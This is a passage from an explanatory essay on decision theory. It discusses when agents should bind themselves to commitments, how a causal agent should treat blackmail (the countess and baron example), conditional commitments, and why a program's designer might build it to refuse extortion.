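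Binding early also means binding on less information. *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, which discusses agents that commit before they learn, argues that the world, especially one full of other agents, is too complicated for anyone's starting beliefs to cover everything relevant. A sensible agent would therefore hesitate to commit itself forever. Kokotajlo says he once resolved to follow, from then on, whatever policy had looked best before he learned anything new, and is now glad he couldn't really bind himself to it.

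Waiting gives the agent time to learn, but a causal agent pays once it finds that a blackmailer is already bound. It can still bind itself afterwards to deter the next one. If the countess expects ten more blackmailers, all of whom would notice that she had bound herself, binding herself after paying the first saves her 100 in total.

A conditional commitment can avoid some of these problems, if the agent can state the right conditions. The agent shouldn't bind itself to refuse every demand backed by a penalty, because a hitchhiker bound that way couldn't credibly promise the driver his $1,000. The commitment would have to distinguish enforcing a deal from extortion, for instance by whether the agent would have accepted the whole arrangement beforehand. DiGiovanni argues that commitments conditional on the other side's, like those of the flexible lawyers in the divorce, work well when both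 sides want the same outcome and only need assurance. They don't settle how two parties should divide $100 when each insists on a different fair share.

A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* suggests a more selective rule for the countess. She would refuse anyone who would have left her alone if they had been sure she would refuse. She would pay anyone who would have threatened her regardless, unless they or someone else had deliberately made them that way to get paid. So she would pay a man who has always been vindictive but refuse the baron, who bound himself for the money. This removes the baron's reason for binding himself, provided he knows the rule and believes she can find out how he came to be committed. If he could pass for a man who had always been vindictive, she would pay him.

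No rule that a causal program adopts for itself will stop a blackmailer who works from its original code, but the program's maker can still do something. Soares and Fallenstein observe that under CDT, a program should pay once the virus is out, but someone building a program for this situation should build one that refuses. The maker writes the code before anyone can copy it, so the maker's choice affects what the researcher will read.
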